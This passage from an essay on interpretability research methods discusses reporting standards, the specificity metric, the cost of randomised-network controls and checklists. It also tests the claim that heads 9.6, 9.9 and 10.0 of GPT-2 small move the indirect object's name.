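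- guidelines that the community develops from these discussions and experts check
- records that link each claim to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on

With such records, a reader who learned that an ablation result was wrong could look up which later claims relied on it. Biologists already have minimum reporting standards for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. But the platform would work only if people used it, and they might still review mostly well-known findings.

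Barez and colleagues consider this proposal largely conceptual and offer specific measures. They want studies to report how well attribution scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, how stable it is, whether its components cause the behaviour, and whether it helps people. One measure, specificity, divides an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on all tested behaviours. If ablating some heads lowers the target score by 3 and two control scores by 1 each, specificity is $3/5$, or 0.6. Adding ten more controls that each fall by 0.3 would reduce it to 0.375 for the same heads, so a specificity score means little without the list of controls.

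### Cost, checklists and practical tools

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation could be too expensive for large studies, especially if it includes experiments with people. Causal scrubbing can also be very slow, because its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, however, argues that many controls need little computation. Twenty randomised networks are enough for a single test at the 5% level, and researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty. This is convincing for probes, which train quickly, but sparse autoencoders need much more computation because a fair comparison means training another autoencoder on each randomised network.

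Checklists can also give false confidence. An author could list several safe assumptions and leave out the doubtful one, or report only the metrics on which a circuit does well. Lan and colleagues want their guidelines to set only minimum requirements and to count as one consideration among many. Lin and Liu would ask reviewers to distinguish real tests of assumptions from routine statements. Both suggestions still require a reviewer who understands the experiment.

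Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering and see no need for causal claims. A monitor that reliably predicts misbehaviour is useful even if nobody knows why it works. Lin and Liu accept this, and their rule applies only to papers that use causal language. A useful tool still needs to be compared with a fair baseline, though. If a deception probe does no better on a trained network than on a randomised one, it may be relying on particular words, and a keyword search might do the same job. Early exploratory work can skip most of these tests, as long as its authors present the results as hypotheses.

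### Testing "these three heads move the name"

The claim that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 of GPT-2 small "move the name" could mean several things, and each needs a different test.

| Possible meaning | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The heads copy the names they attend to | Compare their copying with that of other heads | Over 95%, against under 20% for the average head |
| The model needs them | Delete all three | The logit difference falls by 5% |
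| No other heads can do the job | Delete them from the circuit and the model | The model still works |
| They output the indirect object, whatever else the text contains | Repeat the indirect object's name | The model more often prefers the wrong name |

The evidence that the heads copy names is strong. Wang and colleagues also found a correlation above 0.81 between a head's attention to a name and how much the head raised that name's logit. Comparing the heads with a randomised GPT-2 would add little, because a head with random weights would almost never place the same name among the top five of about 50,000 tokens. The average trained head is a stricter baseline.

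The deletion results count against "these three" if it means "only these three". By Barez and colleagues' formula, the heads' necessity score is just 0.05, because backup heads take over. A circuit with these three name movers but no backups would clearly fail a completeness test. With the three deleted from both the model and the circuit, the model's logit difference is still about 3.4, while the circuit's should be close to zero because it has no head left to copy the name.

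In the original templates, the indirect object is always the only name that isn't repeated. The last test separates these two properties. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the indirect object's name. In one prompt, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John gives some milk to someone the model has to name. GPT-2 rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The test measured the whole model rather than the three heads, but it suggests that the heads' output depends on repetition as well as grammar.

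Causal scrubbing could test more directly what the heads' outputs contain. For a prompt whose answer is "Mary", a researcher would replace each head's output with its output on another prompt that has the same answer but a different template, place and second name. If the logit difference stayed about the same, the heads' contribution would depend on little besides the name. Redwood Research, which developed causal scrubbing, applied it to the indirect-object task, and one of the researchers later called the results mediocre.

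This evidence supports the claim that, on sentences built from these 15 templates, the three heads attend mostly to the unrepeated name and raise its logit, and other heads can do much the same if a researcher removes those three.
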